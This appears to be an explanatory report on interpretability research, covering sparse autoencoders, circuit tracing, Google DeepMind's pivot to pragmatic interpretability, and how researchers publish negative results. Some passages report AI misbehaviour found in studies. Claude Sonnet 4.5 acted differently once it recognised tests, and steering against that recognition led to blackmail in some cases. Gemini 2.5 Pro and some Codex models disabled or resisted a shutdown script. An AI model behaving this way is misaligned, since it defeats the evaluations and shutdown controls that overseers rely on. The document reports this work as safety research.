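Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, said that understanding a graph took a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while models now reason for thousands of words before answering.

Part of the clutter comes from latents that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no latent fired on all twelve. To get around this, they grouped latents by hand, which is slow and probably loses information. Larger transcoders reduce the reconstruction error but make the latents even more specific.

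SAEs produce the same overload, since even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of which concern grammar or individual words. Anthropic's team continued to use SAEs heavily. In October 2025 the team described latents that fire on eyes in prose, in faces made of typed characters and in the code for simple drawings. Suppressing a "smile" latent made Claude Sonnet 4.5 draw a frown.

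The June 2026 update described a simple response from researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme. They averaged the activations over each whole message, from either the user or the model, and trained an SAE on the averages. They tested it on Alibaba's openly available Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, an ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

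Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two kinds of SAE. Given the active latents, it had to pick the right message out of ten. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged SAE and 95 per cent with the ordinary one, whose latents often reveal particular words. But when asked which set of latents described a message more completely, it chose the averaged SAE's 77 per cent of the time. The averaged SAE thus summarises better but loses detail. The comparison included only SAEs, so it can't show whether either is more useful than having a model read the conversation and summarise it.

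Anthropic and Google DeepMind both still used SAEs to explore unexplained behaviour, so their positions on SAEs were closer than their announcements suggest. They differed more clearly on improving the method. Anthropic found a new way of starting the training that improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, while Google DeepMind's team no longer considered improving that trade-off a priority.

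### Putting activations into words

Lindsey and colleagues had called their method a stepping stone. They did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term tool and thought they would quite likely publish significantly different methods, which they soon did. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the team's posts, lists a December 2025 project in which language models learn to answer questions about their own activations. In May 2026 the team followed it with natural language autoencoders, training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

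Such methods could spare researchers from reading thousands of latents, but the descriptions they produce may still be unfaithful. A sentence about an activation can be plausible without being true, and it's harder to check than an arrow in a graph, which at least predicts what should happen when someone suppresses a latent.

### The price of admitting a limitation

Anthropic arguably gave up little by publishing these limitations. The successful examples remained the main content of both papers, and nobody had to withdraw a claim. Listing many weaknesses also protects a team, because it can point to the list when someone finds a failure. By this standard, Kantamneni and Engels took a bigger risk when they reversed their own recommendation of SAE probes.

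The better counterargument is that stating specific limitations gave later researchers something to work on. Kamath and colleagues used the same prompts about Aunt Sally and the Second World War on which the original method had failed, so readers could see what had improved. The March paper had also proposed training transcoders directly for faithfulness, and Olah tried a version of this less than five months later. The general remark that the method captures only a fraction of the computation gave them no comparable starting point.

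It's hard to know how much the written lists of limitations contributed to fixing them. Anthropic's team had studied attention since 2021 and might have repaired that gap without publishing it. The team gave an equally concrete example of the problem of inactive latents, but had no obvious remedy and made much less progress on it. Progress seems to have depended at least as much on whether a limitation was fixable as on how precisely the team described it.

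The lists also covered the graphs' accuracy more thoroughly than the need for them. Lindsey and colleagues did ask whether they could have guessed the mechanisms without their method. They thought not, but called this answer subjective because they hadn't recorded their guesses beforehand or made a blinded comparison.

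## December 2025 to late 2026: Google DeepMind changes strategy and others retest sparse autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues had not compared circuit tracing with simpler ways of learning the same things about a model. At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made such comparisons central to a new strategy it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders in March. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it also gave up the larger goal behind them, the near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks.

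The team's new goal was to help ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, turns out well. The team would take on any problem that served this goal and suited its skills, even if the work didn't explain a model or didn't involve its activations. In a list of likely objections, the team asked whether it was just giving up, and answered "Maybe?"

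### What Nanda thought had not worked

Nanda had been moving in this direction publicly for months. Soon after the March post, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research asked him on stage whether the team had given up on SAEs, and Nanda replied, "Basically" (Clymer and Nanda, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, 2025). A year earlier, he had thought there was a decent chance that SAEs were a very big deal. Now he went further than the post, calling it hopeless to expect the right SAE to decipher a model's concepts perfectly. He conceded that it's hard to show that a technique isn't worth pursuing, because somebody might fix it tomorrow.

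In July 2025 Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Wiblin summed up the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Nanda had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

He also used a famous result to show how a finding can mislead when several explanations fit it. Researchers in David Bau's group had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed the stored fact. But when a later prompt mentioned the tower before a question about where Barack Obama was born, the model again answered Rome. Nanda, who still admired the paper, thought the edit had left the old fact in place and added a new one so strong that it overrode everything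 else.

He was blunter about his own team's work in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately. In the written post, the team also admitted to "significant tactical errors". A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error allowed anyone to do. This criticism covers the period of the team's gated SAEs, so it goes further than the March post, which mostly concerned how SAEs performed.

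### Reasons for the change

The team had several technical reasons to doubt that anyone would soon reverse-engineer a large model. SAEs and related methods still left significant errors. Larger SAEs found concepts in the errors of smaller ones, which suggested that the errors weren't just interference between overlapping features. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts may also compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Newer models are harder to study because they work through many steps, use outside tools and generate text partly at random.

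The researchers' overall impression was that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They thought interpretability had succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. They couldn't rule out that reverse engineering would work with more time, and they didn't ask others to stop working on it.

The team also saw new opportunities. Models now did things that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested. Researchers had also become better at training specific faults into models, which lets them check whether a method can find those faults.

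### The new rules

Under the new approach, each project needs a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would matter for AGI, and the proxy task is an objective test on today's models that measures progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would convince them they were closer to the goal.

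Researchers should then try the simplest methods, such as prompting, linear probes, or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They should develop something more complicated only when these fail.

The team also allows projects driven by curiosity, with a time limit that it aims to set at two weeks in its own work. By then, a researcher should either have found a proxy task that confirms the discovery or move on. They can extend the limit only once.

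The confirmation shouldn't rest on interpretability concepts. For example, a latent that affects the output and has a description mentioning tests is weak evidence. It's stronger evidence if steering with a direction made from prompts about tests changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. By this standard, readable latents were never enough to show that sparse autoencoders worked.

The team acknowledged that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases and still miss any real deception.

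### Two cases offered as evidence

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0 per cent, because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded activations on a prompt about a test and on a prompt about a real user, and subtracted the difference from the model's activations:

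$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the two prompts give activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference is (2, 0), and with $\alpha$ at 1, an activation of (4, 2) becomes (2, 2). After this kind of change, Sonnet's rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although Google DeepMind's researchers would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such steering easier.

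The case supports trying simple methods early, but gives little support for choosing a proxy task at the start. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told Google DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful before then.

The 8 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's researchers doubted this. But several other directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail, so the result depended on which direction Lindsey's team used.

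In the other case, which was the team's own, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. From its chain of thought, it seemed confused about whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

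### More SAEs, for other people to use

The team kept SAEs in its new strategy as a way to find things nobody had thought to look for. In a project the team supervised, researchers studying false answers with an SAE came across latents that fired depending on whether the model had any information about a name. They could steer with these latents to make the model invent facts about unknown people or refuse to answer simple questions about known ones.

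The team's second collection of SAEs was also much larger than its first. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, roughly five times as much as for the original. The company was evidently still spending heavily on SAEs, although the team repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

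### Curiosity and small steps

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under the December post that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He particularly valued approaches whose success people could recognise before they had to rely on them.

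Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who the team said had held many of its new views long before it did, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. He thought that methods such as reading a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. So their disagreement was largely about how much safety one can gain without a deep theory, which no result about SAEs could settle.

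Bau, whose group had done the Eiffel Tower research, answered the post in a talk at a December workshop. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compared pragmatic researchers to the Venetian glassmakers who made spectacles around 1600. Spectacles were very useful, but Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons by pointing lenses at the sky, which had no practical purpose. Bau thought AI offered a similar chance to study what thinking is.

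A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added this context to the published version. The revised example is less of a challenge to Google DeepMind, whose rules also allow curiosity-driven work in a promising setting. The two-week limit is still a difference, though the team said the right length varies and is longer for some work, such as new model designs.

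The team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it to do. Its main counterargument was that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. It offered no measurements to support this and admitted it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded.

### Can a proxy task reward understanding?

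Another worry is that proxy tasks will favor methods that produce less understanding. Suppose two teams want to know why a model resists shutdown, and one studies its activations while the other rewrites the prompt. Studying activations takes more time and equipment, but both teams face the same test. If prompting does better, funders and researchers may drop the work on activations even if it would have taught them more.

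Google DeepMind's team answered that a task can test understanding directly, and gave Anthropic's auditing game as an example. But the team admitted, as Marks had, that searching the training data could also work in that game, so even this task didn't reliably require anyone to understand the model. In the interview with Clymer, Nanda had added that the comparison was also unfair to methods that ignore activations, since researchers had spent a year getting good at SAEs and no comparable time on those methods.

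A few days after the post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on weight-sparse transformers, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He wrote that knowledge of a mechanism is more likely to carry over to future models than a fix that works for unknown reasons. He thought the field already had good ways to measure progress, including causal scrubbing. But every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strongest tests he could think of, so researchers had to use weaker ones.

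His main evidence was his own team's research. In 2022 other researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of an ordinary model. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it had built to be readable. A commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

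Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of interpretability, thanked Nanda for announcing the change and wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." But he thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable, which was why he had left interpretability off his list of unsolved safety problems.

### Random directions do surprisingly well

In 2026 several groups tested the assumptions behind SAEs. None of the studies below repeated the March 2025 experiment on harmful requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about the team's judgement.

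Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features could be 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity, then looked for a latent direction close to each true feature.

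All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which would normally look like a fairly good reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents for every activation, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, whereas BatchTopK, which lets the number of latents vary, found 3 of the 3,200.

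The artificial activations were probably more crowded than real ones, and crowding increases interference between features. They had one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B had one active latent for every 7 to 29. On *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data, the best SAE design had detected common features far more successfully. The new result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, but the 9 per cent figure isn't an estimate of the share of features that SAEs recover from a real model.

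For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a control similar to one Bricken and colleagues had tried in 2023, but randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more.

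The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. Their latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and their reconstructions explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent. They did as well or better on a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

However, a soft-frozen direction is far from random. Suppose it starts at $u$ and needs to represent a feature $v$ at right angles to $u$. It can move to

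$$w = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to $u$ and 0.6 to $v$. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this SAE can learn a great deal. With fully frozen directions, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Only on probing with a single latent did the fully frozen version keep up, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. Given tens of thousands of random directions, one will usually happen to fit the concept. That makes single-latent probing a poor test of whether an SAE has learned a concept.

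The researchers, most of them at Russian institutions, had themselves proposed an SAE design in 2025. They presented the results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Unstable features and unreliable benchmarks

If an SAE finds a model's real features, training it on less data should still produce many of the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) by comparing SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the latents one to one and counted a match only when both the encoder and decoder directions were similar enough.

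For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference. Two SAEs can divide up the same information differently, so the unmatched latents aren't necessarily wrong, but a researcher who finds an interesting latent can't assume that another SAE would contain it. Ghosh and colleagues, from IBM and universities in India and the United States, had no SAE design of their own to defend and mainly wanted to know whether SAEs could be trained with less compute.

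Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. David Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random choices within the test. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of each can tell them apart:

$$|\Delta|^* \approx 3.93\,s$$

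One test removes the latents linked to a concept, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that concept more than probes for other concepts. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094 and $s$ was 0.021, so two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for the test to tell them apart. With 500 latents removed, the score was steadier but fell as the SAE trained, as if training made the SAE worse. A related test, which uses latents to remove a misleading pattern from a probe, had the same fault. Chanin recommended that researchers stop using both tests, which derive from work by Marks and colleagues, including SHIFT.

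Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those 7 measured only reconstruction. On nine others, a different design scored best in each of the three runs. A developer who relied on a single run of one of these nine measures could easily have adopted the wrong design.

The most reliable test of usefulness used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks, so noise is less likely to explain why SAEs did poorly on them. But if most benchmarks are this noisy, researchers could also have missed real improvements, which makes it harder to assess Google DeepMind's prediction that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field. Chanin develops SAE methods himself and helped create *SynthSAEBench*, which he used for part of the audit. Nanda, Conmy and Marks helped build SAEBench.

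### Back to neurons

Researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs give smaller circuits than neurons do. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by estimated importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and set each of the others to its average value. They scored the circuit's faithfulness much as Redwood had scored causal scrubbing, but measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb instead of measuring the model's loss. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than setting every unit to its average.

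Earlier comparisons had used the output of each layer of neurons, which mixes the neurons' values. Using the neurons' own values instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

The researchers also repeated Anthropic's experiment on state capitals. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Neurons have the practical advantage of being part of the model, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error.

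The study doesn't show that neurons are as readable as latents, because a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task. Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who work at Stanford and the AI research organisation Transluce, were presenting their own tool and had earlier led AxBench, where SAEs also did worse than alternatives. But Nanda, who had worked on SAEs, had reached a similar view, telling Clymer that he should have checked more often whether interpreting neurons directly worked well enough.

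### Where SAEs won

The December post cited one exception to the poor probing results. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they were worse when the data were only in English.

A broader success came in October 2026. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAEs to match items across different systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof-checking programs. Their method runs each item through a language model, records the strengths of the latents and ranks the candidates by similarity. It gives rare latents more weight:

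$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{N}{1 + n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $n$ is the number on which the latent fires. Out of 1,000 items, a latent that fires on 999 gets a weight of 0, and one that fires on 9 gets about 4.6. Common latents therefore get little or no weight, because they give little information about any one item.

The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 9B with a Gemma Scope SAE. The score is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

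| Matching task | Text comparison | Raw activations | SAE, no weighting | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Terms, Chinese to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| Anatomy, mouse to human | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.788 | 0.886 |

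The weighted SAE beat raw activations on every task with this model, and on all but one with Llama 3.1 8B. It also beat a random dictionary with the same weighting, so the learned directions mattered. This is better evidence for SAEs than a high interpretability score, because Korznikov and colleagues had nearly reproduced such a score with soft-frozen directions.

The result is compatible with the March 2025 judgement. Google DeepMind had labelled examples of harmful requests to train a probe on, while this method needs no examples of correct matches. Without the weighting, SAEs did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain over raw activations was 0.45, on Metamath, but the gain there over a simple comparison of the text was only about 0.05.

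Yang and colleagues at the University of Illinois were promoting their own method, but they included a demanding comparison with an embedding model trained specifically to find related texts. The embedding model beat the SAE on eight tasks and scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the theorems. They suspected that those theorems might have been in its training data, but acknowledged that they might have been in Gemma's too.

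## What prompted the reports, how long they took, and what made them credible

The table compares eight cases in which researchers published evidence against a method they had developed or promoted. It leaves out general caveats that accompanied a claim. It also leaves out Google DeepMind's change of strategy in December 2025, which was mainly a decision about priorities.

| Method | Claim | Negative report | Delay | Stated trigger | Outlet | Successor ready? |
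|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable architectures, including SoLU | June 2022 | October 2023 | 15 months | Failed experiments and a worked counterexample | Part of a long paper | Yes, SAEs |
| Causal scrubbing scores | December 2022 | 2023 | A few months | Scores nobody could interpret | Comment under the original post | No |
| Information measure for dictionaries | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months | Failure on a real model | Part of the same long paper | No |
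| SAE latents as classifiers (Anthropic) | October 2023 | October 2024 | 12 months | Mixed results against raw activations | Informal note | No |
| Local interaction basis | May 2024 | May 2024 | None | Little or no gain on language models | Paper and summary | Partly, sparse dictionary learning |
| SAEs at Google DeepMind | April 2024 | March 2025 | 11 months | Loss to linear probes, other studies, known defects | Informal post | No |
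| SAE probes (Kantamneni and Engels) | Late 2024 | February 2025 | A few months | Larger study with stronger baselines | Paper and post | No |
| Transcoders for circuit tracing | March 2025 | August 2025 | Under 5 months | A doubt already raised in the original paper | Informal note | Partial repair |

The longest delays were for readable architectures and SAEs, which had taken up much of their teams' time. Most of the other ideas were small enough for a few people to test in a few months. Large projects take longer to test properly, so a long delay isn't good evidence that a team was reluctant to publish.

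The delay for SAEs also depends on the starting date. It is 17 months if counted from Anthropic's October 2023 paper, which is longer than the 15 months for architectures. Starting from Google DeepMind's own work, either its first progress update or Gemma Scope, makes it shorter than 15 months.

There is a good argument for counting from October 2023. When Anthropic announced that paper, Bricken and colleagues felt that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The later losses to linear probes suggest that the scientific problem was still unsolved. But the claim was Anthropic's, so the 17 months measure how long the field took, not how quickly either team corrected itself.

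How long the reports took also depends on which end date is chosen. Conmy co-wrote the discouraging study of unlearning in October 2024, less than three months after the release of Gemma Scope. If that study is the end date, Google DeepMind's researchers were among the quickest to report negative results.

### Testing the possible triggers

Four of the eight reports compared the method with a simpler one, and all four date from May 2024 or later. By then researchers had begun to make this comparison, and some worked harder on the baseline than before. The arrival of a better baseline can't explain the timing, because the simpler methods, linear probes and principal component analysis, are much older than SAEs.

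Results from other studies mattered most at Google DeepMind, but the agreement between these studies is less independent than it looks. Two of the three parallel projects that the team's March 2025 post cited had team members among their authors. The third, AxBench, came entirely from outside and introduced a rival method.

Researchers' time seems a more likely trigger than the expense of computing. Bricken and colleagues mentioned having spent "a significant amount of time" on architectures before giving up, and Redwood's change of direction began when Shlegeris asked whether interpretability deserved so much of his team's effort. Computing expense fits less well because Google DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs nine months after its negative report.

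Four of the eight reports appeared only in a comment, a post or an informal note, where it is easier to publish a failure that wouldn't fill a paper. In its May 2023 notes, Anthropic explained that some of the notes were minor points it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". But although the team had this informal outlet and used the same issue to announce its focus on dictionary learning, it didn't describe its failed work on architectures there.

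Only the report on architectures came with a clear replacement. Most of the other teams had nothing better to offer for the same purpose, so researchers do sometimes admit a failure without a new method to promote. They may still be more willing to admit one when they already have other work they prefer or are looking for some. This was true of the teams in the three largest changes of direction, at Anthropic, Redwood and Google DeepMind.

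Eight cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since several usually occurred together. The teams also reported the triggers themselves, and they may not have known or mentioned all their reasons.

### What makes a report believable

A failure tells us more if the test was one the method should have passed. Suppose we think a method is equally likely to be useful or useless. On an easy test, a useful method passes 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 30 per cent. If the method fails, the chance that it is useful drops from 50 per cent to

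$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.125$$

A useful method might pass a hard test 30 per cent of the time, and a useless one 5 per cent. If a method had a 50 per cent chance of being useful before the test, failing it lowers that chance only to 42 per cent.

Google DeepMind's negative result is more informative because the team chose a task it expected to suit SAEs. Marks disputed the choice, complaining of "bad judgement in selecting downstream applications" where interpretability had a realistic chance of being useful. Nanda agreed that the tasks could be substantially better and asked for suggestions. If Marks is right, the test was harder than the team believed and the failure is less informative. By contrast, Olah designed the data for his toy model to make a transcoder go wrong, so the model shows that the fault can occur but not how often it does.

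Attempts to rescue a method are useful because they counter a common bias in the opposite direction. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) collected statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own published findings. One of them, Richard Lucas, described excluding participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found the reason compelling, but his team would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out the way they wanted.

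Google DeepMind's researchers also looked for a problem after disappointing scores, and retrained their SAEs on chat data. This gave the method another chance to succeed, so its continued failure is more convincing than the first result.

Published data and code let others find mistakes the team missed. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported that women preferred more attractive make-up when their testosterone was high. A colleague who planned to use their data and code in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. Within days the two agreed that the key effect was no longer significant, and they asked the journal to retract the article.

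Negative results need the same checking. Redwood published the list of tokens it used in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* and the code for choosing them. Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests used an open model and open SAEs, but some of the test data was internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. Anthropic's classifier study is even harder to check, because it used a closed model and prompts that Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't obtain.

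The table scores the cases on these points and on three others: whether the conclusion stayed within the evidence, whether the researchers visibly changed their work, and whether other researchers found something similar.

| Case | Favourable test | Rescue attempts | Outsiders can check | Narrow conclusion | Changed own work | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable architectures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
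| Causal scrubbing | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information measure | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAE latents as classifiers | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Local interaction basis | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| SAEs at Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| SAE probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transcoders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

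These scores are judgements, and some columns matter more than others. The report on architectures scores fairly well, but readers can check only its one-neuron example, not its experiments, and that matters more than any of its other scores. Its conclusion also covered architectures in general, although the team had mainly tried to make activations sparse in small models.

Google DeepMind's conclusion is rated "partly" because its claim about current SAEs and harmful requests was narrow, while its prediction that SAEs would probably not transform the field was much broader. Other studies also found that linear probes usually beat SAEs, but none has repeated the experiment on harmful requests.

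Kantamneni and colleagues have the strongest case, because they gave SAEs several chances to succeed, used openly available models and withdrew their own recommendation. *AxBench*, from the month before, and the later *SynthSAEBench* independently support the basic finding that linear probes detect known concepts better than SAEs do.

### Why moving on weakens the testimony

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it harms the person making it. Rohrer and colleagues apply this to science, arguing that researchers are probably biased in favour of their own studies, so if they lose confidence in one anyway, the evidence against it may be particularly strong. Researchers also know details that readers can't see, such as analyses they tried and left out.

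A negative report is more credible when the team has something to lose by publishing it. Suppose a method is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A team that depends on the method might publish a negative report 40 per cent of the time if it is flawed and 4 per cent of the time if it is sound. The report would then raise the chance of a flaw from 50 to 91 per cent. A team that has already found other work might publish one 60 per cent of the time if the method is flawed and 20 per cent if it is sound, because publishing a doubtful result would do the team less harm and help explain the move. Its report would raise the chance of a flaw only to 75 per cent.

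Anthropic's report on architectures is the clearest example of the second situation, because SAEs were ready as a replacement. Google DeepMind is in between. The result was awkward because it had recently invested heavily in Gemma Scope, but it also supported the new direction Google DeepMind was announcing. Kantamneni and Engels had the least to gain, because they had no new method to replace SAE probes.

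A team's motives for publishing don't make its report false, and a team that is leaving a line of work may be more candid about it than one that has to defend it. Motives are a greater concern when readers can't repeat the experiment and have to rely mainly on the team's account.

### What happens to scientists who admit errors

Research on other scientists suggests that admitting an error damages their reputations less than they fear. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a fictional Researcher X, who had published an interesting result. They then rated X again after hearing about various later events. The table gives the change in ratings, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

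| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing the failure helped X's ethical reputation more than a successful replication did, although it made people less confident that the original result was true. People rated X worst for simply moving on. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers answered in much the same way but were more forgiving about moving on. Despite these ratings, the researchers thought that a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with dull, reliable results.

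*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) came to a similar conclusion from an experiment with 281 published scientists, mostly recruited through psychology channels. Participants imagined that a large study had failed to replicate a finding. The finding was either their own or another scientist's, and the original author either admitted having probably been wrong or insisted that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to the author's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

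When participants judged another scientist, they rated the expected damage at 2.09 on average if the scientist admitted the error and 2.38 if the scientist refused. Admitting the error made no significant difference to social judgements, such as whether participants would want to collaborate with the author. Participants expected much more damage when they imagined themselves as the author, with an average of 2.87 compared with 2.24 for someone else. Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the harm. However, many participants came through Twitter and may have been unusually sympathetic to replication.

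*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) interprets this research less hopefully and suggests that scientists' worries may be well founded. In the survey by Ebersole and colleagues, ratings of a researcher's ability and ethics fell when someone else failed to replicate the researcher's result. The ratings recovered, and rose above their starting point, if the researcher accepted that the result might be wrong or investigated why the two studies differed. Admitting the problem therefore still seems to be the better response to a failed replication.

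A later paper separated admitting doubts from changing one's methods. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) had people in Germany read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr Romberg. In different versions, he either doubted or stood by one of his earlier findings, and planned to adopt no, some or many reforms in his future research. In the first of their two studies, they analysed answers from 337 people, after excluding 184 who failed checks, read too fast or asked for their data to be left out.

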